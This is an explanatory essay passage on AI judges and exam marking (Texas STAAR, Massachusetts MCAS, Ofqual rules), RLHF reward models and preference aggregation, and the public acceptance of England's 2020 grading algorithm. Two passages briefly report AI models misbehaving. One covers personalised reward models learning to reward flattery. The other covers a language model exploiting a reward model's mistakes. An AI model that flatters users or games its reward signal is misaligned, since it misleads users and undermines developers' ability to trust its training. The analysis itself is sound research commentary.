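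A high tau can also overstate how good a judge is if the systems differ greatly in quality, because almost any judge can separate a very weak system from a very strong one. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) found that some evaluators ranked systems well only within certain ranges of ability, despite high correlations overall. Subjective work is even harder to judge. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), on marketing ideas, found that the correlation between judges' rankings of AI models and those of human panels was typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often changed the order of the models.

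### Correcting the average with a few human marks

Evaluators that are unreliable on single cases can still be useful for estimating an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels and get a valid estimate, whatever the quality of the machine. Suppose an exam board wants to know the average mark that examiners would give to a large set of essays:

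1. The AI marks 10,000 essays, and its marks average 12.0.
2. The board picks another 400 at random from the same pool. Examiners and the AI both mark them, and the averages are 12.9 and 12.1.
3. On these 400 essays, the AI was too low by an average of 0.8. This is the correction, or "rectifier".
4. The board adds the correction to the AI's average for the large set, which gives 12.8.

In the general formula, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents it, g is the AI's mark and z is the examiner's. There are U essays with only an AI mark and L essays with both:

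estimate = (λ/U) Σ g_j + (1/L) Σ (z_j − λg_j)

The first sum covers the U essays and the second covers the L essays. λ sets how much the estimate relies on the AI. It was 1 in the example, and at 0 the board would use only the examiners' marks. The AI's average is added once and subtracted once, so any bias cancels out on average.

A better AI marker makes the estimate more precise. Suppose both sets of marks have a standard deviation of 4, and the correlation between them is 0.8. With the examiners' 400 marks alone, the estimated average would have a standard error of 0.20. Adding the AI's marks would reduce it to 0.13, about what the board would get from 900 marks by examiners.

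None of this makes any single essay's mark more reliable. If the board added 0.8 to every AI mark, the order of the essays would stay the same, and the gap between the AI's mark and the examiner's would still have a standard deviation of about 2.5. If the gaps are normally distributed, around 43% of essays would be more than two marks away from what an examiner would give, and the board would not know which ones, even with a very good estimate of the average.

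There is also a limit to how much human labelling an AI judge can save. With unlimited AI labels and the best choice of λ, the share of human labels still needed is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the AI's labels and the human ones. For answers that are either right or wrong, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also describes this result.

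Suppose a new model answers 80% of questions correctly and a judge grades 80% of the answers correctly. Even if the judge's only errors are rejections of correct answers, which is the most helpful pattern, ρ² is only 0.375. A developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs 625 with it.

The limit matters most for the newest AI systems, because there may be no judge clearly better than they are. It does not necessarily apply to an AI that marks school essays. In the exam board's example, ρ² is 0.64, so the AI could in principle save almost two-thirds of the human marking needed to estimate the average.

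### AI and human markers on the same work

Human markers disagree with each other too, as Ofqual's own research on examiners found, so a fair test compares an AI with people on the same work. Haldar and Hockenmaier did this for the MT-Bench conversations that at least two people had judged:

| Judge | Agreement with the majority human vote | Alpha with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 82.7% | 0.478 |
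| Qwen 3 | 71.9% | 0.426 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1% | 0.396 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 66.8% | 0.385 |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.6% | 0.239 |

People beat every AI judge on both measures, but Qwen 3 came much closer on alpha. The percentages may exaggerate people's lead, because a person's own vote may have counted towards the majority. No judge, human or AI, came near an alpha of 0.8.

The result also depends on who the human raters are and which quality they rate. On a set of news summaries, experts rating factual consistency agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.798, and the best AI judge agreed with them at 0.726. For fluency, the experts' alpha was 0.588, and some AI judges agreed with them less than chance would predict. Experts and paid online workers agreed little, with an alpha of at most 0.247, so an AI judge can look good or bad depending on whose ratings the researchers treat as correct.

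The e-Assessment Association, which represents the digital assessment industry, reports in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that one exam-marking project agreed with moderated marking on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses, and passed the less certain ones to people. The association does not say whether agreement meant exactly the same mark. At 91% agreement, 900 of every 10,000 responses would have a mark that differed from the moderated one, although human review may have caught some of them.

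### Texas

Since December 2023, software has scored the written answers in Texas's state tests, known as STAAR. According to the Texas Education Agency, the software scores every answer first, and at least 25% of answers then go to human scorers. A human score replaces the computer's, according to San Antonio Report, but up to three-quarters of answers get only a computer score. The Austin Chronicle reports that the state hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024, down from roughly 15,000 the year before, and saved about $9.8 million.

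Some districts saw more zeros after the change. In ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, the state's defence is that those students wrote off-topic answers or did not answer the question. It also cites a 2023 study in which the software was about as reliable as human scorers checking each other's work. The first results were a poor basis for comparison because, as The Texas Tribune (2024) noted, most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score.

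Districts and parents can ask for a person to re-mark a test. The fee is $50, which the state waives if the score changes because of an error. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that the district sent 5,420 tests for re-marking and 35% came back with higher scores. The year before, scores rose on about 43% of more than 4,600 tests.

These figures do not show that the software got a third of all scores wrong, because the district had good reason to pick tests that looked too low, as with challenges to A level grades, and a second human marker would change some human scores too. To compare the software with human markers fairly, the state would have to re-mark random samples of computer-scored and human-scored answers without telling the markers which were which. Still, roughly 1,900 Dallas students had their scores raised, so their first scores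 were too low by the state's own standard, and they found out only because their district asked. The new scores took weeks, and some students believed in the meantime that they had failed.

A state spokesman said that the automated scoring engine had graded none of the answers involved in a larger correction in 2026. Those answers were very short, such as a number, word or phrase. The state re-marked them on more than 1.6 million exams, and about 1.7% of the exams, some 27,000, gained marks. Eleven districts were affected, according to Texas Public Radio (2026), and five of them got higher official ratings as a result.

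### Massachusetts

In summer 2025, a technical problem with the AI grader gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's MCAS tests, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July while reviewing preliminary results. One essay's score seemed to be off by one point and another's by two. She re-marked a third essay, which had scored 0 out of 7, and gave it a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others.

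State officials said the problem affected an average of one or two students' scores in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district, so the figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the corrections left the student's overall result unchanged.

The error rate was under 0.2%, far lower than any disagreement rate in the experiments on judges. Even if all 1,400 essays had lost six points, the state average would have fallen by only about 0.01 points out of 7. No check on averages would have caught that, and a random sample would have contained very few of the wrongly scored essays. The teacher found the problem because she could read the essay next to its score.

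### What Ofqual allows

In England, an AI system cannot be the only marker of a student's work. Ofqual told exam boards this in September 2023 and repeated it in a policy paper in April 2024. The rule is based partly on Ofqual's regulations, which describe an assessor as "a person", as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains. Ofqual (2024) also gave other reasons, including possible bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how the AI reached a mark.

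Exam boards may use AI to check or support human marking, for example by flagging marks that look wrong. Schools and colleges may do the same for work they mark themselves. Under *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from the vocational awarding body City & Guilds, assessors can use AI tools but remain fully accountable for the marks.

In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Joanna Williamson was a little more open in a working paper published the same day. She accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking with the right safeguards, but finds no general case for it in high-stakes exams yet and wants separate evidence for each qualification. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 and put more emphasis on innovation, but its regulatory approach "remains the same",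 according to the announcement in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

The e-Assessment Association replied that human marking is imperfect too, and that the question should be whether AI can improve it. That is a fair point about accuracy, and on some tasks AI may already agree with examiners as well as they agree with each other. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reported that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, raised a different problem with MPs. He thought students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and expected appeals to be "complex and difficult" if an AI had been the main marker. A human reviewer could re-mark the script, but might be unable to explain the first mark.

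## What do reward models do to individual preferences?

Developers also use AI scores to train other AI systems. The model that produces these scores is called a *reward model*, and it learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. A student can at least see the mark her essay got, but someone who uses a chatbot never sees the rewards that influenced its answers and cannot tell whose preferences they came from.

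### From choices to rewards

A developer shows people a question with two answers and asks which they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number, its reward, and the developer adjusts the model until the rewards predict the choices as well as possible. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, it predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model then predicts 60% for A, so it is calibrated.

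The developer next trains a language model to write answers that get high rewards, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Without any restraint, the language model can drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model. Let π_0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training maximises

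Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_0(y))

where β is the weight of the penalty. The best solution makes π(y) proportional to

π_0(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are 1.5^(1/β) to 1:

| Penalty weight (β) | Odds of A to B | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% |
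| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

The reward model is the same in every row and describes the population correctly. But with a weight of 0.1, the 40% of people who prefer B get it only about once in 59 answers.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the 60% means. If everyone slightly prefers A but picks it only 60% of the time, nobody loses much when the system always gives A. The Bradley–Terry formula suits this case because it can describe one person who chooses a little inconsistently. But if 60 people in 100 always choose A and the other 40 always choose B, collecting one choice from each person produces the same data, much like the two worlds of rain in Roth and colleagues' example. A developer would have to question the same people repeatedly to tell the two cases apart.

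Real disagreement is common. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two early projects in which trained labellers disagreed with each other or with the researchers on 23% and 37% of comparisons. It also cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which language models often gave the most common opinion a probability of over 99%.

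The starting model, which has not yet been trained on preferences, can also distort the result. If it gives B 99 times in 100, the same training with a weight of 0.1 produces A only 37% of the time, even though most people prefer A. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one answer almost never appears, "preference collapse". When they drew random pairs of answers from two small language models, the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability. They suspect that length was partly responsible, since the probability of an answer is the product of its word probabilities and so is much lower for a long answer than for a short one.

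### What averaging leaves out

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who made the choice. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The reward model learns that users dislike the information, so the chatbot stops giving it to the students who need it.

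Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 0.1 units of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 1 unit. Mentioning the grant then helps by 0.12 units on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1). But if everyone chooses the answer that suits them, 80% of choices favor leaving the grant out. These choices show which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. A reward model fitted to them scores the answer without the grant higher by ln(4), and with a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds against mentioning the grant are about a million to one.

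With more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
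|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time. B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, the trained model would have given A 98% of the time. It is hard to justify to either group why getting the answer it prefers should depend on whether the developer included C.

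People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

The reward model ranks answers by their true average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because income affects one answer far more than the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

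In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this can reduce average benefit. They describe the reward model as fitting a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. An alignment method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half the achievable average benefit.

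They assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry formula of their own. A person's benefit from any answer lies between 0 and 1, and a number k sets how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is about 2.5 when k is 5 and 5 when k is 10.

Their proof uses a population that splits evenly on every comparison. With k = 5, suppose that 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. The two effects cancel, so A wins about half its comparisons, as does every other answer. The data therefore don't identify A as the better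 answer, even though its average benefit is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08.

Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. At k = 10, its distortion is between 5 and 25 if the trained model may depart freely from the starting model. Limiting how far it may depart can make the distortion grow exponentially with k. The reward model fits the pairs people compared most often and can be badly wrong about pairs they rarely saw. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices, but Gölz and colleagues show that the usual method for this has the same distortion.

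An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum worst-case loss. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. With either method, a real population may lose much less than the worst case. But a good average does not necessarily help a minority. In the 60/40 example, unrestricted Nash learning would give A every time.

### Same accuracy, different answers

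Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher reward to the answer people preferred. Equally accurate reward models can rank the same answers differently, which is a case of predictive multiplicity.

In an early demonstration, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random numbers used in training. Accuracy barely varied. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. They agreed far more often than chance would predict, but a developer's arbitrary choice between the two models would often have changed the answer.

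Combining five reward models made the results more robust, but did not help when all five made the same mistake. For example, systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. Those reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

Larger and newer reward models disagree as well. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model also put "homosexuals" almost last, among fragments of computer code. The researchers suspect that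 words for minority groups appear too often in the answers that labellers reject as unsafe.

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced the difference to the base model, the language model from which the developer builds the reward model. The researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on about 100,000 comparisons or more mostly closed it, but did not close the gap between either model and a third base model, Qwen. Another team's reward models, trained with a different method, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000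 comparisons.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and most users never ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever. But the developer's choice of base model, which has nothing to do with what the labellers wanted, affected the rewards even when the labellers made identical choices.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. If the gap between A and B were 0.041 instead of 0.41, the reward model would rank them the same way and be just as accurate. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model would produce A 60% of the time instead of 98%.

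Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if the rewards for a language model's likely answers are too close together, training becomes very slow, however accurate the rewards are. In one experiment, they treated an existing reward model's scores as the true human preferences, then squeezed those scores together without changing their order. The resulting rewards were perfectly accurate, but a language model trained with them improved more slowly than ones trained with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of its own answers correctly. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, because the language model could eventually exploit a less accurate reward model's mistakes. Which of four public reward models worked best also depended on the language model being trained, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

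Larger gaps between scores can also do harm. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the top reward models agree with people's preferences 94% of the time on one standard benchmark and 84% on its harder successor, but can give different scores to equally good answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a meaningless gap of 0.2 makes the trained model give one of two equally good answers 88% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed. High accuracy on clear-cut pairs is weak evidence of accuracy in these cases, where individual preferences matter most.

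### Remedies that treat everyone alike

In the 60/40 example, suppose the 60 and the 40 are different people who each want the same answer every time. The developer's options then have these results:

| What the system does | Majority gets its preferred answer | Minority gets its preferred answer | Everyone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, penalty weight 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 59.7% |
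| Gives A 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Gives A and B equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives each person the answer they prefer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the system does not know who is asking, it can help the minority only by failing more of the majority. If its answers match the 60/40 split, it satisfies 52% of people, the same figure as for the exam board that drew names from a hat. Each person's result also becomes arbitrary, since they might get A today and B tomorrow.

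Xiao and colleagues designed a method that matches the split in preferences. They replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes each answer's probability proportional to e^r(y). The bonus also encouraged gibberish when it applied to every possible text, so they restricted it to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The restricted version reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% in one language model and 41% in another. But in one setting, answers became almost twice as long, and the text became somewhat less predictable, which often means less fluent.

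Another approach is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that everyone finds acceptable then looks different from one that half the users love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which labellers had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the reward model which. They then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often the harmful answer got a higher score than a safe one. The cautious scores in the table use a value near the bottom of the predicted distribution instead of its average:

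| Reward model | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Full distribution, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers used it cautiously. The best version then roughly halved the failures but lowered accuracy by two points. Caution also has a drawback when people simply have different tastes, because it can favor a bland answer that nobody minds over two excellent answers that each suit half the users.

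Comparisons alone may not determine the distribution either. If the rewards are normally distributed, the 60/40 split fixes only the ratio of the average gap to the spread, so a small gap with little disagreement fits as well as a large gap with a lot of disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding rough labels of each answer's quality. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports some success at detecting disagreement. As human raters disagreed more about whether answers were correct, the share of predicted distributions with more than one peak rose from 37.6% to 62.0%. But more than a third of the distributions had more than one peak even when raters disagreed least, so a developer could not treat multiple peaks as proof that people were divided.

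### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who knows the relevant groups can train the system to maximise the average reward of whichever group does worst:

max over π of [min over groups g of the average reward of π in g]

In the 60/40 example, this rule gives A and B equally often and satisfies half of each group. With a 99/1 split, it would still do so, satisfying only 50% of people when always giving the majority's answer would satisfy 99%. The rule ignores group size by design, so the way a developer divides people into groups can change everyone's answers. A group that likes none of the answers can also dominate the calculation while gaining almost nothing.

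*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects the choice between maximising average reward and protecting minorities to a debate in political philosophy between Harsanyi, a utilitarian, and Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off. It adds that even maximising the average over different types of people may require knowing each labeller's type, which developers often don't record.

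If the system also knows a user's groups when it answers, it can give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for this that works when groups overlap. They require that, in every group on a list, no fixed mix of answers would beat the system's answers by much, a condition similar to multicalibration. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the group got about 93% of the benefit it would have got from the best fixed mix of coffees, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

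The theoretical guarantee covers the worst case and is much weaker than this result. Even with a million comparisons for a single question, four possible answers and ten groups, it allows some fixed mix of answers to beat the system by about 58% to 42% in a group that makes up a tenth of users.

The method works best when the members of a group agree. If they want different things and the system knows nothing else about them, the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved applies within the group. A low-income student who has already arranged her funding might get the Pell Grant advice because other low-income students want it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that responds to a user's demographic group can rely on stereotypes instead of observed preferences. Ofqual had a similar worry in 2020, when it rejected predicting each student's grade from historical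 data.

### Rewards for one person

Personalised reward models try to avoid this by learning from the individual's own choices. Nobody makes enough choices to train a whole model, so developers usually assume that people's preferences are different mixtures of a few shared components. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that estimate a new user's mixture from a handful of preferences. In the simplest version, person i's reward for an answer is

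r_i(y) = w_i1 f_1(y) + w_i2 f_2(y) + …

where each f measures something such as brevity or warmth, and the weights w belong to that person. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several variants, including ones that assign people to types.

A few choices can reveal a lot about a person's preferences if the components are right. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and everyone picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time. A system that gives everyone short answers suits 60% of people. If it sees one choice from each person and follows it, it suits 90%, and if it follows the majority of three choices, it suits about 97%. Real preferences are less clear-cut, and someone whose tastes fit none of the components may gain nothing.

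The strongest objection to personalised reward models is that they can learn to flatter. If a student keeps choosing feedback that praises her essays, a model trained on her choices will give praise a higher reward, even if criticism would help her more. Reward models trained on many people's choices can favour flattery too, since most people like praise, but the people who prefer honest criticism lower the reward for flattery. A purely personal model removes their influence. Personalising is easier to defend for length and tone than for facts. If 40% of people prefer a false answer to a medical question, the system should not give it to them.

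Personalisation also needs data that users may not want to give. In the Pell Grant example, a system has to know or guess a student's income to tell whether the advice matters to her. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) examines whether developers can learn the range of people's preferences without knowing who made each choice. That could protect the labellers' privacy, but the system would still need some evidence about each new user. A college-advice chatbot could ask whether cost is a concern and let the student decide how much to reveal, although a student who has never heard of the grant may not see why she should answer.

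## When do people accept an automated judgment?

In August 2020, the public rejected grades calculated by a model and accepted teachers' grades that nobody had shown to be more accurate. *Legitimacy* can mean this kind of acceptance, which researchers can measure. It can also mean justified authority, which a decision-maker has when people have good reason to accept the decision, even if they don't. People may accept an unjust method, or reject a defensible one because they don't trust it.

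### What the statistics regulator found

*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, published in 2021 by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, is the fullest official account of why people rejected the grades. It found that the four nations used different models, but none won public confidence. A mistake in one formula is therefore unlikely to explain the rejection.

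The exam regulators had relied heavily on a model to give each student a single grade per subject, hold national standards steady and disadvantage no group. In the office's view, they never fully explained how uncertain the results would be. Ofqual could have told students, for example, how often its model had been wrong in testing. The office thought more discussion of such limits might have helped public confidence. That discussion might also have caused an outcry in June, but Ofqual would then have had time to change its plans.

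The regulators consulted the public, but where they tested whether people would accept the method, they asked mostly about the process and not about its effect on individuals. This helps explain how most respondents to Ofqual's consultation could support standardisation a few months before the protests. Someone can sincerely want grades to mean the same at every school and still refuse to accept a D produced by standardisation.

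Quality checks had the same gap. The regulators analysed the results thoroughly, but largely in aggregate. Few people looked at individual students' grades before results day, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. The office said it was "predictable" that the media would be interested in students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions, and thought the regulators should have examined such cases beforehand.

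The office also found that many people believed the models had marked down poorer students, even though the regulators' analyses showed that average gaps between social groups had not widened. It called this belief a key cause of the anger. Familiarity also mattered, since most people don't understand how statistics help to set grade boundaries every year, but they trust the process because it has existed for a long time.

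The office based its review on public documents and meetings with the exam regulators, so its explanation of public opinion is an informed judgment. It doesn't show how many students would have accepted their grades if Ofqual had explained them better.

The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* adds that the public never got to debate the most important choice, which was how to use the statistics. Ofqual used them to change individual students' grades. It could instead have used them to find schools whose grades looked too generous, and asked those schools to justify or revise them. National results would have risen more, but fewer students would have received a grade different from the one their teachers gave them. The society thought this approach could have been lawful and fair, despite the shortage of time.

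The Office for Statistics Regulation feared that public bodies would now avoid statistical models altogether, and quoted Gavin Williamson's promise in January 2021 to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". In a shorter article, *Securing public confidence in algorithms*, it warned that an algorithm could provoke a backlash however "right" it was. The office therefore wants ministers who commission a model to ask whether people will accept it even if it works.

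The Royal Statistical Society worried that the plans for grading in 2021 made too little use of schools' past results, even as a check on unusually generous grades. The government had relied too heavily on a model in 2020 and now risked making the opposite mistake.

### Outcomes, explanations and appeals

Students in 2020 faced a low grade, a poor explanation and a weak appeals process all at once, so we can't tell from their reaction which mattered most. Heaton and colleagues (2023), in *"The algorithm will screw you"*, analysed 18,239 tweets about the affair and found that people blamed the algorithm as well as Ofqual and the government. But people who tweet are not a representative sample, and we can't tell from their blaming the algorithm what would have made it acceptable.

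Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reports an experiment unusually close to the events of 2020. Students on an online course marked each other's work, and software adjusted the marks to correct for differences between markers. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system equally whatever they were told. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted it less, unless they also got a short explanation of the adjustment. More detail, including the original marks, reduced their trust again. Students in 2020 could similarly compare their grade with the one their teachers had submitted.

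Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked online workers to judge an algorithm that decided who got a valuable qualification on their platform. Workers rated the algorithm fairer if it decided in their favour. The decision affected their ratings more than being told that the algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups did.

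In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) used an imaginary loan application to study the separate effects of explanations and appeals on 267 participants. An explanation made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both made the decision seem fairer overall. Human oversight had no detectable effect, so institutions may not reassure people by saying that a person is involved.

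None of these participants had lost a place at university, so the effects may differ in size for people who have. A favourable result probably still makes people more likely to accept a judgment, since most people can't observe how accurate a system is but know what it decided about them. This is consistent with the public's acceptance of teachers' generous grades in 2020. Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a judgment is justified, because an institution could gain it by being generous or by offering a soothing explanation of a bad decision.

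### Are people owed judgment on their own work?

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator with no evidence except those two figures. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, and a civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not. Yet most people think the spectator should win. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised this case in 1977, and it has become a standard puzzle about statistical evidence.

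*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) explains the reaction in terms of *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the truth been different. A witness would probably not have reported seeing the man climb the fence if he had bought a ticket, but the attendance figures would have been much the same either way.

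A student's exam script is sensitive evidence, because she would probably have written better answers if she had known more chemistry. Her school's results from 2017 to 2019 are not sensitive to what she knew, because they were fixed before she took the course. Her place in the 2020 ranking is partly sensitive. If she alone had been better at chemistry, her teachers would probably have ranked her higher. But if the whole class had been better, with the same GCSE results, the ranking and every grade could have stayed the same.

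However, giving a student a C doesn't accuse her of wrongdoing, as a verdict can. Enoch and colleagues also argue that courts should care about sensitivity mainly because of incentives. If courts fined spectators based on attendance figures, an individual would gain nothing by paying for admission. That argument is weaker for 2020, because students had done most of their studying before the government cancelled the exams. It would be much stronger against using such a model every year, because a whole class might work harder without getting better grades.

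Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, raise another objection to group-based judgment, based on Kant's principle that people must never treat others merely as a means to an end. On this view, a benefit to one student can't make up for a loss to another, because no single person enjoys the total. This objection applies directly to shrinkage, which trades losses for some students against gains for others.

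Their practical advice is less convincing. They prefer fairness measures based on how a system treats people to measures based on its errors. One of the measures they prefer, demographic parity, requires results to be independent of a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. An exam board that assigned grades by lottery would satisfy this requirement without considering anyone as an individual.

Another of their preferred measures is more useful. *Individual fairness* requires similar people to get similar results:

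d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′)

x and x′ describe two people, f gives each person's result, d measures how far apart two people or two results are, and L is a constant. If two people are identical in every relevant way, the right-hand side is zero, so they must get the same result whatever L is. In an ordinary exam, two students with the same marks on the same paper always get the same grade. But in 2020, two students who would have written equally good scripts could get different grades because they went to different schools.

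Whether that broke the rule depends on what d includes. It did if only the students' own work is relevant, but not if a school's record counts as a relevant difference between its students. The formula can't resolve this moral disagreement.

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that the contrast between individual and group judgment is mistaken because all judgment relies on generalisations, including judgment that seems to be about one person. A court believes an eyewitness because people with a clear view are usually right. By the same reasoning, an examiner who reads a few hours of a student's writing infers how much chemistry she knows from what such answers usually indicate.

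This is a good reply to the view that using group information is always wrong. Excluding that information can also make decisions worse, as the earlier examples of shrinkage show. But although every judgment generalises, some generalisations are better than others. Generalising from a student's answers at least starts from something she did. Her school's past results come from what other people did, and she can't improve them or show that they misdescribe her.

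In *"We Are All Different"*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) argues that treating people as individuals is compatible with using statistics about them. It requires the decision-maker to use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. This standard survives Schauer's objection. An employer fails it by rejecting an applicant because of her age group without reading her application, but may meet it by reading the application and also considering statistics.

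Ofqual's model did badly by this standard. In large classes, it made almost no direct use of a student's centre assessment grade or her GCSE results. Ofqual had worried that predicting her grade from her own past results would be too much like profiling. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, ignoring those results could be worse, because they were at least information about her.

Ofqual could answer that mock exams and teachers' grades were unreliable. That is a reason to give them less weight, but not to ignore them when a student's record is very different from her school's.

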